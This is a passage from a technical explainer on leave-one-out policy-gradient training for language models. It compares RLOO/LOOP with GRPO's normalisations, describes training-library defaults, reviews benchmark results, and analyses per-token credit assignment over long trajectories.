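to the objective, where clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token that had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the updates push its probability up until it passes 0.12, where the expression becomes flat and the gradient vanishes. If the advantage is negative, the push stops below 0.08. Lambert points out that clipping never removes the gradient of a token that has moved the wrong way, so later updates can still pull it back.

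The same relative limit allows very different absolute changes. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, while a token with probability 0.001 reaches it at 0.0012. Lambert notes that clipping can therefore stop a model from learning a rare but important token, such as the start of a useful line of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' method, Leave-One-Out PPO or LOOP, puts leave-one-out advantages into this clipped objective. For trajectory $i$, with $\ell_i$ tokens written by the policy, the objective is

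$$L_i=\frac{1}{\ell_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

and the sum covers only those tokens. After collecting a batch, the program shuffles the trajectories, divides them into small batches and updates the policy on each, possibly going through the whole collection several times. The advantages stay fixed throughout. LOOP needs no critic and keeps a single copy of the language model in memory.

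On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and none has reached a limit, so the gradient of each term is $A_ig_t$. Chen and colleagues conclude that LOOP reduces to RLOO if the program makes one update on the whole batch and then discards it. However, the formula above still contains the factor $1/\ell_i$, which is absent from the leave-one-out estimate. The reduction is exact only if the program leaves that factor out or uses a single ratio for the whole trajectory, as Chen and colleagues do in another version of LOOP.

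Training runs differ in how much they reuse trajectories. Apple's code release for LOOP splits the 240 trajectories into batches of 32, so one pass makes about seven updates. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains research agents over as many as 75 rounds of tool use and makes two updates per batch. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained with LOOP but lacked the computing power to reuse trajectories, and so calls the resulting models "effectively RLOO".

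Most systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters, even when a batch is used only once. Lambert describes a second importance weight to correct for this mismatch, the ratio of the training program's probability to the generating program's, capped at a constant such as 2. The cap introduces a small bias but prevents a few tokens from dominating the update.

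### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO samples and scores groups in the same way and uses the same clipped objective. Its advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Subtracting the group mean differs from the leave-one-out baseline only by the constant $K/(K-1)$, so the division is what sets the two advantages apart.

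Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so GRPO gives the success an advantage of $0.875/0.33=2.65$ and each failure −0.38. GRPO code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $K-1$, gives 2.47 and −0.35. The leave-one-out values are 1 and −0.14. The values for other groups of eight are as follows.

| Successes | Leave-one-out: success | Leave-one-out: failure | GRPO: success | GRPO: failure | GRPO value ÷ leave-one-out value |
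|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.86 | −0.29 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it does not change which attempts in the group the update favours or in what proportion. But the factor varies between groups. Relative to an evenly split group, a group with a single success gets 1.5 times as much weight in GRPO as it does with leave-one-out advantages. Changing the learning rate cannot undo this, because the same rate applies to all prompts.

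The effect on the training objective follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt, so that $\nabla p$ is the direction that raises it fastest. If $c$ of the $K$ attempts succeed and the program subtracts the group mean without dividing, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the average gradient is

$$\frac{c(K-c)}{K^2}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)} .$$

Averaged over $c$, this is $\frac{K-1}{K}\nabla p$, so every prompt's success rate counts equally. The first fraction is exactly $\sigma^2$. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves one factor of $\sigma$, and the average GRPO gradient becomes $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]\,\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. In very large groups $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

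$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

GRPO then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ across prompts instead of the average success rate, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. This function is steepest near $p=0$ and $p=1$, so a small improvement on a very hard or very easy prompt raises the objective more than the same improvement on a prompt of medium difficulty. The next table gives the weight on $\nabla p$, relative to a prompt that the model solves half the time.

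| Success rate | Leave-one-out | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

The reweighting is mild in small groups, because a lone success among eight has an advantage of at most 2.65. Increasing the group size to find rare successes also strengthens the reweighting.

### The dispute over the division

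Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, objects that the division gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones, which it considers the most informative. That is true of the one unusual attempt in a group but not of the group as a whole. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the GRPO advantages add up to 5.3 when one attempt succeeds and 8 when four do. The leave-one-out totals are 2 and 4.6. The division brings the two groups' totals closer in proportion, but the evenly split group still has the larger total.

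Graded rewards make the problem worse. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is at least 0.33. With a reward such as the fraction of tests passed, the standard deviation can be close to zero. Tai and colleagues give the example of two attempts with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30, whose leave-one-out advantages are 0.50 and −0.50. If the rewards differed by only 0.02, the advantages would be 0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give 1 and −1 in both cases, so a trivial difference or a scoring error would have as much effect as a large difference.

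Chen and colleagues tested the division by adding it to LOOP and changing nothing else. In the best run of each version, the share of ordinary AppWorld test tasks that the agent completed fell from 71.3% to 61.9%. The averages over three runs were 66.4% and 59.6%, with margins of 4.8 and 3.5 points, so the true drop may well be smaller than the nine points between the best runs. The reward was the fraction of unit tests passed, and the division does most harm with rewards of this kind, so the experiment is weaker evidence about mathematics problems whose answers are simply right or wrong.

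Lambert gives the main argument for keeping the division. When nearly every attempt at a hard prompt fails, the one that succeeds may be the most valuable example in the batch, and removing the division reduces its weight. But the division also increases the weight of a lone failure on an easy prompt by the same factor, and that failure might come from a real gap in the model's ability or from a faulty test or a wrong answer key.

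The division also makes the size of an update independent of the reward's units, as Hugging Face notes. This helps when a batch mixes tasks scored on different scales. A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This controls the overall scale without changing the relative weight of prompts, because the divisor is the same for all of them. For the same reason, it does not reconcile different scales within a batch.

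Two related methods compute the baseline or the scale differently. ReMax subtracts the reward of one extra response, which the model generates by always choosing the most likely next token. REINFORCE++, an option in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group.

### Averaging the loss over length

The factor $1/\ell_i$ in LOOP's objective also appears in the original GRPO. It makes the objective average over the tokens of each response, whereas the policy gradient sums over them. If two failed responses have the same negative advantage, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token in the longer response is penalized a quarter as much as each token in the shorter one. Among successful responses, each token in a shorter response gets more reinforcement. Liu and colleagues argue that a policy trained this way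 learns to keep its correct answers short, while its wrong answers get longer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the averaging caused some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses during training. DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, and many people took the longer responses as a sign that it was learning to reason at length.

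Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of each response's own length. Without GRPO's two divisions, its gradient on fresh samples is the leave-one-out gradient up to a constant factor. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on competition mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but after it levelled off, only GRPO's kept growing. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was comparable. Because the comparison removed both divisions at once, it does not separate their effects, although only the division by length treats long and short responses differently.

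Liu and colleagues also found the same averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, even though PPO's formula does not contain it. Some of the code was older than GRPO. They suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging is harmless. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that leave the averaging out.

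A third rule, from a GRPO variant called DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. All tokens then have the same weight, so a response of 4,000 tokens has four times the influence of one with 1,000. The update still depends somewhat on length, because a batch with long responses has a larger divisor and so a smaller update. Dividing by a constant avoids this dependence.

Averaging per response counts each attempt equally, which seems natural because rewards measure whole attempts. Lambert calls this the intuitive choice, but also describes its side effects. It also stops a few very long responses from dominating the gradient and its noise. Lambert reports that developers often choose whichever rule keeps the loss most stable. Tai and colleagues average within each trajectory, although their agents read and write up to 128,000 tokens. They therefore combine leave-one-out advantages,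 which are unbiased, with a rule that gives the tokens of long trajectories less weight.

### What training libraries do by default

Because of these disputes, readers can no longer tell from an algorithm's name what a program computes. These are the defaults for GRPO and RLOO in Hugging Face's TRL library, according to its documentation and 2026 copies of it, *rloo trainer* and *grpo trainer*.

| Setting | GRPO in TRL | RLOO in TRL |
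|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mean of the whole group | Mean of the other attempts |
| Division by standard deviation | Yes, within each group | No |
| Averaging over length | Over all tokens in the batch | None; adds up the log-probabilities of each response |
| Drift penalty | Off | In the reward, with $\beta=0.05$ |
| Importance ratio | One per token | One per response |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 1 |

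TRL's version of GRPO has dropped the drift penalty and the original averaging, which *grpo trainer* marks as "not recommended", but it still divides by the standard deviation, which is disputed. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect, so the choice between one ratio per token and one per response matters only when a user raises the number of updates.

Other libraries treat the leave-one-out baseline as a setting within GRPO. In Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, GRPO's advantage is the default, and users switch to RLOO by changing the advantage estimator. Dong (2025), *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, presents a version for the AReaL library that turns on the leave-one-out mean and turns off the standard deviation, but still averages over each response's length. This RLOO version therefore has the length bias that Liu and colleagues describe. In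 verl, the penalty in the loss is off by default, and *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* instructs users to turn it on for GRPO.

Published settings can also make clipping almost inactive. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the settings for DeepSeek-R1, which used 16 attempts per question, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and a clipping width $\varepsilon$ of 10. With that width, a token's probability must grow elevenfold before clipping stops a positive update. Clipping never stops a negative update, because the lower limit is −9 and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

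## How well has it worked in practice?

RLOO became known through experiments with short responses, which compared it with PPO and with simpler methods that avoid reinforcement learning. Later tests on tasks that take thousands of tokens are harder to interpret, because the systems being compared usually differ in much more than how they compute advantages.

### Short responses scored by a reward model

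Ahmadian and colleagues trained models to summarize posts from a dataset called TL;DR and to reply helpfully and harmlessly in dialogues collected by Anthropic. They used Pythia-6.9B for both tasks and Llama-7B for the dialogues only. A reward model scored each finished response during training. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference responses and picked the better of each pair. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

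| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 responses per prompt | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a critic as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
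| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RAFT samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns directly from pairs of responses that people ranked, without sampling any during training.

With four responses per prompt, RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 percentage points, but the leave-one-out baseline accounts for only part of that gain. In the Llama column, 20 of the 32 points come from replacing PPO with a policy gradient that keeps a critic as its baseline but drops PPO's clipping and its blending of the reward with the critic's later predictions. Replacing the critic with a running average adds 3 points, and switching to RLOO adds the remaining 9. RLOO also has the model write more responses to each prompt, so those 9 points reflect both that change and the new baseline.

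The comparison with RAFT is cleaner, since both methods can use the same number of responses. RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. RLOO uses the bad responses in training to make them less likely, whereas RAFT discards them. RAFT also depends on the reward model ranking the best response correctly. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell much further than RLOO's.

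The smaller differences may not be reliable. On the Pythia dialogues, RLOO did 4 points better with two responses per prompt than with four. Theory predicts the opposite, so the gap may be due to chance. The PPO training run may also have gone badly. Its Llama model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, so training had probably converged on very short answers, which a better-tuned run would have avoided.

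Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for language, but Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to starting from random or weakly trained networks. They argue that such a simple method can do well with a pretrained model because the model chooses among a few likely tokens at each position, which makes its updates much less erratic. Two of their measurements fit this explanation. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off improved the reward slightly. The reward also fell as PPO relied more on its critic, as it would if the critic had little noise to remove.

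However, the explanation was tested only on short text. The context was limited to 512 tokens, and Llama's replies averaged between 16 and 104 tokens, depending on the method. The total score of a 5,000-token response has perhaps a hundred times as many terms as that of a 60-token response, all multiplied by one advantage, so low noise at 60 tokens doesn't guarantee low noise at 5,000.

### What it saves

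Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) compared the memory use and speed of RLOO and PPO on the same summarization task. RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory. It ran twice as fast as PPO with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter one.

Most of the memory saving comes from dropping the critic, though probably not all of it. A network in training takes 16 bytes per parameter, and a frozen one takes 2. If PPO's four networks are the same size, PPO needs 36 bytes per parameter and RLOO needs 20, which is 44% less. The rest of the saving must come from the memory that holds intermediate results, or from other differences between the two programs.

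Hugging Face's larger model, trained with two responses per prompt, won 78.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, slightly above Ahmadian and colleagues' best result. Hugging Face started from different fine-tuned and reward models, so this confirms that the method can be reproduced but doesn't show that either version is better.

In the same experiments, the program computed one importance ratio for each response, and clipping discarded 20–40% of the training data, compared with about 3% for PPO. In theory, RLOO should lose no data to clipping when each batch gets one update. Hugging Face attributed the loss to rounding differences between generation and training, which were pronounced in the 16-bit number format bf16. A ratio for the whole response multiplies these small errors together. The post's worked example is poor evidence for this explanation because it adds up ten tokens for one side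 of the ratio and nine for the other. Over the nine tokens they share, the ratio is about 0.98, not 12. Rounding errors do accumulate over a response, but it is unclear how much of the lost data they explain.

### A long task: AppWorld

Chen and colleagues ran the first serious test of the leave-one-out baseline on long tasks, using LOOP to train Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld's simulated apps. The small training set covered 24 scenarios, each a template for a few related tasks, and excluded the hardest level. Each attempt could last up to 40 rounds of code and output, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

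The best of three runs completed 71.3% of the ordinary test tasks. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model that had no training on AppWorld, completed 61.9%. The often quoted margin of 9 points comes from that best run. The three runs averaged 66.4%, which is 4.5 points above o1.

Beating o1 shows that the whole system worked. To learn anything about the estimator, it has to be compared with other ways of training the same model on the same tasks:

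| Method | Tasks completed, average of three runs | Main difference from LOOP |
|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 66.4% | |
| GRPO without a drift penalty | 60.2% | Divides by the standard deviation; includes each attempt in its own baseline |
| LOOP with normalized advantages | 59.6% | Divides by the standard deviation |
| Plain RLOO | 56.3% | One update per batch |

Only the third row isolates a single choice in how the advantages are computed, namely whether to divide by the standard deviation. With that division, LOOP is almost the same algorithm as GRPO and scores within a point of it, so leaving the division out seems to account for LOOP's whole lead over GRPO in the second row. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the lead is about 6 points and the margin of error on LOOP's average is nearly 5.

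The 10-point gap between LOOP and plain RLOO is the largest in the table. Both methods compute identical advantages, so the gap does not come from the baseline. On tasks this slow to run, making several updates from the same trajectories, as LOOP does, worked better than collecting new trajectories for every update.

Chen and colleagues also varied how LOOP computes the importance ratio. One ratio per token worked best, one per turn came second, and one for the whole trajectory did worst. Per-token ratios correct only approximately, but they may work better than the exact trajectory ratio because clipping discards less data. If each of 5,000 tokens becomes 0.01% more likely, every token's ratio is 1.0001, which is well within the usual limit of 1.2. The trajectory's ratio is the product of these, about 1.65, so clipping discards the whole trajectory even though the policy has barely changed.

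PPO with a learned critic scored 50.8%, lower than any method in the table. This is limited evidence for doing without a critic on long tasks, because the comparison tested only one critic, trained on tasks from just 24 scenarios. It also left out VinePPO, which estimates the value of a partial attempt by sampling extra continuations from it. The comparison therefore can't show whether finer credit is unhelpful on these tasks or whether this critic provided it poorly.

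The trained agent scored higher and also behaved differently. It consulted the documentation for an app's functions more consistently, made fewer unwarranted assumptions, invented less information, and recovered from errors more often instead of giving up. The reward did not directly score any of these habits. But they are relevant to almost every attempt, so training provided many comparisons in which attempts with a good habit scored better than attempts without it. There are far fewer such comparisons for a mistake that matters in only one task.

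Later systems have passed LOOP's score. By February 2026, Pu and colleagues had reached 86.9% on the same test with Qwen3-14B, a smaller but newer model. Their method divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. It also uses larger groups, trains on the hardest tasks and rewards only complete success, so its higher score is not evidence that this division helps.

### Agents that search the web

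RLOO is now a routine baseline for methods of training agents. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026), for instance, compares a new method with PPO, RLOO and GRPO on simulated household chores and online shopping. RLOO is also used as the main training method for research agents, which search the web and read pages before answering a question.

Wan and colleagues ran the most careful comparison with GRPO on such an agent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a search tool and a page-reading tool for up to ten turns in a 32,000-token context. A second language model judged whether each final answer was correct. They changed one part of the system at a time, ran each setting three times, and tested the trained agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. Replacing GRPO with RLOO gave clearly better learning curves. The RLOO agent also wrote longer trajectories and read more web pages.

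Wan and colleagues attribute RLOO's improvement over GRPO mainly to generating new attempts for every update, rather than to the leave-one-out advantage. Their version of GRPO refreshed the policy that generates attempts only once every eight updates, so most updates used attempts by a slightly outdated model. To find out which difference mattered, they also tried Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's divisions by standard deviation and length but keeps the outdated attempts. It did no better than GRPO, and they reached their conclusion by elimination. Running GRPO itself with new attempts for every update would have been a more direct test.

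Both of their findings seem to contradict the AppWorld results, where the division did harm and the method with the freshest data came last. The results on freshness are probably compatible, though. Wan and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates and attempts, so fresh attempts could only help. In the AppWorld experiment, LOOP made several updates for each one that RLOO made. Fresh data is better per update, but several updates on slightly stale data can still be better than a single update on fresh data when attempts take a lot of time or compute.

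The disagreement over the division probably comes from the difference in rewards. Wan and colleagues' judge marked answers right or wrong, whereas the AppWorld reward was the fraction of tests passed, and the division does the most harm with graded rewards like that. Neither team tested both kinds of reward, so this explanation is a guess, though the formulas predict it.

Wan and colleagues' finished agent answered 71.1% of the test questions correctly, up from 61.4% for the version they started with. WebSailor, the best earlier agent of the same size in their comparison, scored 66.8%. The improvement of almost 10 points came from a better reward, RLOO, and better training questions, together with more forgiving error handling at test time, which contributed 1.2 points.

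The better questions were partly meant to avoid groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. The model attempted each candidate question 256 times, and Wan and colleagues kept those with success rates in a middle range, which for the harder questions was 2.5% to 10%. At those rates, a group of eight attempts has only an 18% to 57% chance of containing both a right and a wrong answer. That chance rises as the model improves, but early in training many groups would still have provided no training signal.

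*Long-MDR* applied the leave-one-out baseline to much longer trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens and 75 rounds of tool use. The agent, also called Long-MDR, has nine billion parameters and researches questions about images as well as text. Each training step collected 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, with small adjustments for behavior such as repeating a search. Because the grader does not always give the same answer the same grade, the agent's developers did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation, which would have magnified these inconsistencies.

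Long-MDR came first among agents of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five of six benchmarks and second on the other. The closest agent overall was DeepVoyager-VL, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on synthetic examples without reinforcement learning. Long-MDR outscored it on all six benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. The number of tool calls allowed at test time may make a larger difference. On the benchmark where Long-MDR had its largest lead over DeepVoyager-VL, it scored 35.7% with a limit of 50 rounds and 42.3% with a limit of 75.

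There was no GRPO version of Long-MDR, so its results show that leave-one-out advantages can support training at this length, but not that they are better than the alternatives. They were also far from sufficient on their own. The model first learned from about 27,000 example trajectories, and a larger model also guided it on individual tokens for the first five steps of reinforcement learning. The developers started with a limit of 25 rounds and raised it in stages. When they allowed 75 rounds from the beginning, early scores were no better and then declined. Later in the main run, the agent narrowed to a few repetitive search strategies and stopped improving. The developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed with the same advantage formula but a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied behavior, after which scores rose again.

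## What credit does each token receive when the whole trajectory shares one advantage?

Every token that Long-MDR writes in a trajectory gets the same advantage, even though some tokens move the agent towards the answer and others move it away. Splitting the shared advantage algebraically into the contributions of separate decisions shows how much of a token's weight is related to that token.

### The advantage as a sum of contributions

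It helps here to number the decisions from 0, so that $h_0$ is the prompt alone and $h_T$ is the finished trajectory. The value $V(h_t)$, or expected reward from $h_t$ onwards, ends at $V(h_T)=R$, since nothing then remains to chance. Let the contribution of decision $t$ be the change in value across it, $\delta_t=V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$. When all the contributions are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

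$$R-V(h_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t .$$

If each new history is just the old one plus the chosen token, $\delta_t$ is the true advantage of that token. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives this identity for any deterministic environment, including those with intermediate rewards.

An agent's environment is often random, so the value can fall even after a good action, as when a search engine times out on a sensible query. Pan and Schölkopf therefore split each change in value into two parts, $\delta_t=A_t+B_t$. $A_t$ is the change in expected reward from taking the action, averaged over the replies the environment might give. $B_t$ is the further change when the actual reply arrives. They call $A_t$ skill and $B_t$ luck, and give the example of a lottery, where the winner and the loser chose their numbers equally well.

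With a baseline $b$ that depends only on the prompt and on other attempts, the weight on token $t$ is therefore

$$R-b=\underbrace{V(h_0)-b}_{\text{baseline error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\delta_k}_{\text{past}}+\underbrace{\delta_t}_{\text{own}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k>t}\delta_k}_{\text{future}} .$$

Only one term in this expression is the token's own contribution. In a response of 5,000 tokens, the past and future sums contain the contributions of the other 4,999.

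### One failed attempt

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem half the time, and one of its attempts has three steps. It first chooses a good method, which raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. It then makes an algebra mistake, and the chance drops to 0.1. In the last step it fails to notice the mistake and gives a wrong answer, so the chance falls to 0. The steps contribute +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1, which add up to −0.5.

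With an accurate baseline of 0.5, all three steps get a weight of −0.5. The update discourages the good choice of method as strongly as the slip, and it penalizes the last step five times as much as it should.

The error in the credit a step receives from a single attempt averages out over many attempts. If 80% of the attempts that begin with the same first step succeed and get a weight of +0.5, while the other 20% fail and get −0.5, the average weight is +0.3, which equals the step's contribution.

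Attempts that contain the slip succeed 10% of the time, so its average weight is −0.4 rather than −0.7. The extra 0.3 is credit from the good first step, and every other second step the model might have taken gets the same bonus. The average weight over all possible second steps is +0.3, and the slip is 0.7 below that. Because the probabilities of these steps must add up to one, only a step's difference from this average affects what the model learns.

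### Why the other terms cancel on average

The past and future terms cancel for different reasons. Once $h_t$ is known, the past contributions are fixed, so they act as a baseline and add no bias.

The future contributions are still unknown when the model chooses token $t$, and the token may well influence them. But $\delta_t$ already includes any effect the token has on the expected reward. From the new history onwards, the value is as likely to prove too high as too low, in the sense that its expected change is zero. In symbols, for any later decision $k>t$,

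$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_k\,g_t]=\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_k\mid h_k]\big]=0 .$$

The environment's luck also has mean zero once the action is fixed, so it drops out too. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,g_t\mid h_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,g_t\mid h_t\big].$$

On average, then, the shared advantage gives every token the right credit, even though no token's contribution is measured. A finite batch has too few attempts for the cancellation to be complete, and what remains adds noise to the update.

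When a step contributes little, this noise is much larger than the signal. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.51. Attempts that contain it get a weight of +0.5 slightly more often than −0.5, so the weight has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average would be two standard errors above zero only after about 10,000 attempts containing that step, and no training run repeats one line of reasoning that often on one prompt. The model can still learn because a useful habit, such as checking a result by substitution, appears on thousands of prompts and uses many of the same parameters each time.

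### What better baselines would remove

The contributions are uncorrelated with one another, since each has mean zero given everything before it. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the reward. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$ and no randomness from the environment,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[\delta_t^2]=p(1-p).$$

The variance of the reward is fixed and is split among the contributions of all the tokens. With 5,000 tokens and a success rate of one half, the root-mean-square contribution of a token is 0.007, but every token gets a weight of 0.5, about 70 times as large.

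The next table compares four possible weights, assuming the program has access to the true values. The last column gives the mean squared weight for the same 5,000-token response. The figure in the third row is also based on the assumption that the outcome becomes clearer at a steady rate as the model writes.

| Weight on token $t$ | Still mixed in with the token's own contribution | Weights in the failed attempt | Mean squared weight |
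|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | Prompt's value, past, future | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| $R-V(h_0)$ | Past, future | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 |
| $R-V(h_t)$ | Future | −0.5, −0.8, −0.1 | 0.125 |
| $V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$ | Nothing, unless the environment is random | +0.3, −0.7, −0.1 | 0.00005 |

The leave-one-out baseline estimates the prompt's value, and subtracting that value removes the effect of drawing an easy or a hard prompt. Subtracting the value at each step also removes the effect of earlier steps. But even a perfect critic, used only as a baseline, just halves the mean squared weight in this example, and it still penalizes the good first step when the attempt fails. Any baseline between 0 and 1 has this limitation, because a failed attempt has a reward of 0, so none of its tokens can have a positive weight. Rewarding a good step in a failed attempt requires replacing the outcome with an estimate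 of the value after that step, and errors in that estimate can bias the gradient.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar division on simulated movement tasks. They split the gradient's variance into parts due to the agent's situation, the action it chose, and the path it followed afterwards. In a task where the agent moved a point around a plane for 100 steps, subtracting the true value of each situation greatly reduced the action part, leaving the path part much larger. The path part also dominated when they trained a simulated humanoid. These tasks have continuous movements and rewards along the way, so the proportions may not hold for language models. But the result matches the third row of the table, where a baseline for each step leaves the part due to the future unchanged.

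### Longer attempts have larger scores

Length also affects the total score $S=\sum_t g_t$, which the advantage multiplies. The cross terms between tokens cancel in expectation, as they did in the argument for OPO's length weighting, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2=cT,$$

where $c$ is the average squared size of one token's score. This is how a random walk behaves: each step goes in a new direction, and the squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps.

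A 5,000-token response has an expected squared score about 83 times that of a 60-token response, if $c$ is the same for both. When one advantage multiplies the whole score, the variance of the update grows by about the same factor. It would then take about 670 attempts at 5,000 tokens to match the noise level of eight attempts at 60 tokens. If each token were instead weighted by its true contribution, the total noise would be roughly $c\,p(1-p)$ per attempt at any length, provided that large contributions do not tend to fall on tokens with large scores.

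Two things make this comparison less severe. Predictable tokens have scores near zero, so routine text adds little noise. The true gradient can also grow with length, because a good habit may appear many times in one response. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens does not reduce the noise relative to the signal, because it shrinks both.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, connect this growth to a failure they often saw when training with group-mean baselines. Models would improve for hundreds of updates, and then the size of the gradient would suddenly surge and their performance would collapse. The paper's method instead gives each position in the response its own baseline, an average of the group's rewards that gives more weight to attempts whose scores have been large up to that point. It estimates the size of the scores from the token probabilities, so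 it needs no extra gradient computation.

With this baseline, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed stable. Groups of 4 did as well as groups of 32, and using the smaller groups cut the number of generated tokens by more than 65%. Since the change was to the baseline, the result is good evidence that gradient variance contributed to the collapses, but it does not show that the method identified which steps were good. The baseline changes with position but lies between the lowest and highest reward in the group, so every token of a failed attempt still has a weight of zero or less.

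### At most one bit per attempt

There is another way to see how little a shared advantage can convey, which is to count bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), whose lead author, John Schulman, also introduced PPO, gives the argument. The update from one attempt is its score times its advantage. The score depends only on the policy and the tokens it sampled, both of which the training program has before it sees any reward. Whatever the update reveals about the task's reward must therefore come through the advantage:

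$$I(\text{update};\ \text{reward function}\mid\text{history})\ \le\ H(\text{advantage}).$$

The left side is the information that the update carries about what the task rewards, and the right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable it is. With a fixed baseline and a pass-or-fail reward, the advantage has two possible values, so the limit is at most one bit, reached when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 5% the limit is 0.29 bits per attempt, and at 1% it is 0.08. A group of $K$ attempts carries at most $K$ bits, because the $K$ outcomes determine all its advantages.

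If training delivers so little information, a model should need very few adjustable parameters to absorb it. Schulman and his colleagues tested this prediction with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. One run covered about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. This result fits the argument, but a small set of parameters could have been enough for other reasons.

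Thinking Machines also says that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent trained to predict its environment's replies could learn much more from each episode, because those replies contain information that a pass-or-fail reward leaves out.

The information in each outcome limits credit assignment, but not very tightly. Identifying the one token in 5,000 that ruined an attempt takes about 12.3 bits, and a pass-or-fail outcome provides at most one. In principle, an ideal learner that chose its experiments well could find the token from thirteen outcomes. The leave-one-out estimator needs far more because it does not choose experiments or draw inferences. It only adds up the terms from the attempts it sampled, and the irrelevant terms take many attempts to cancel.

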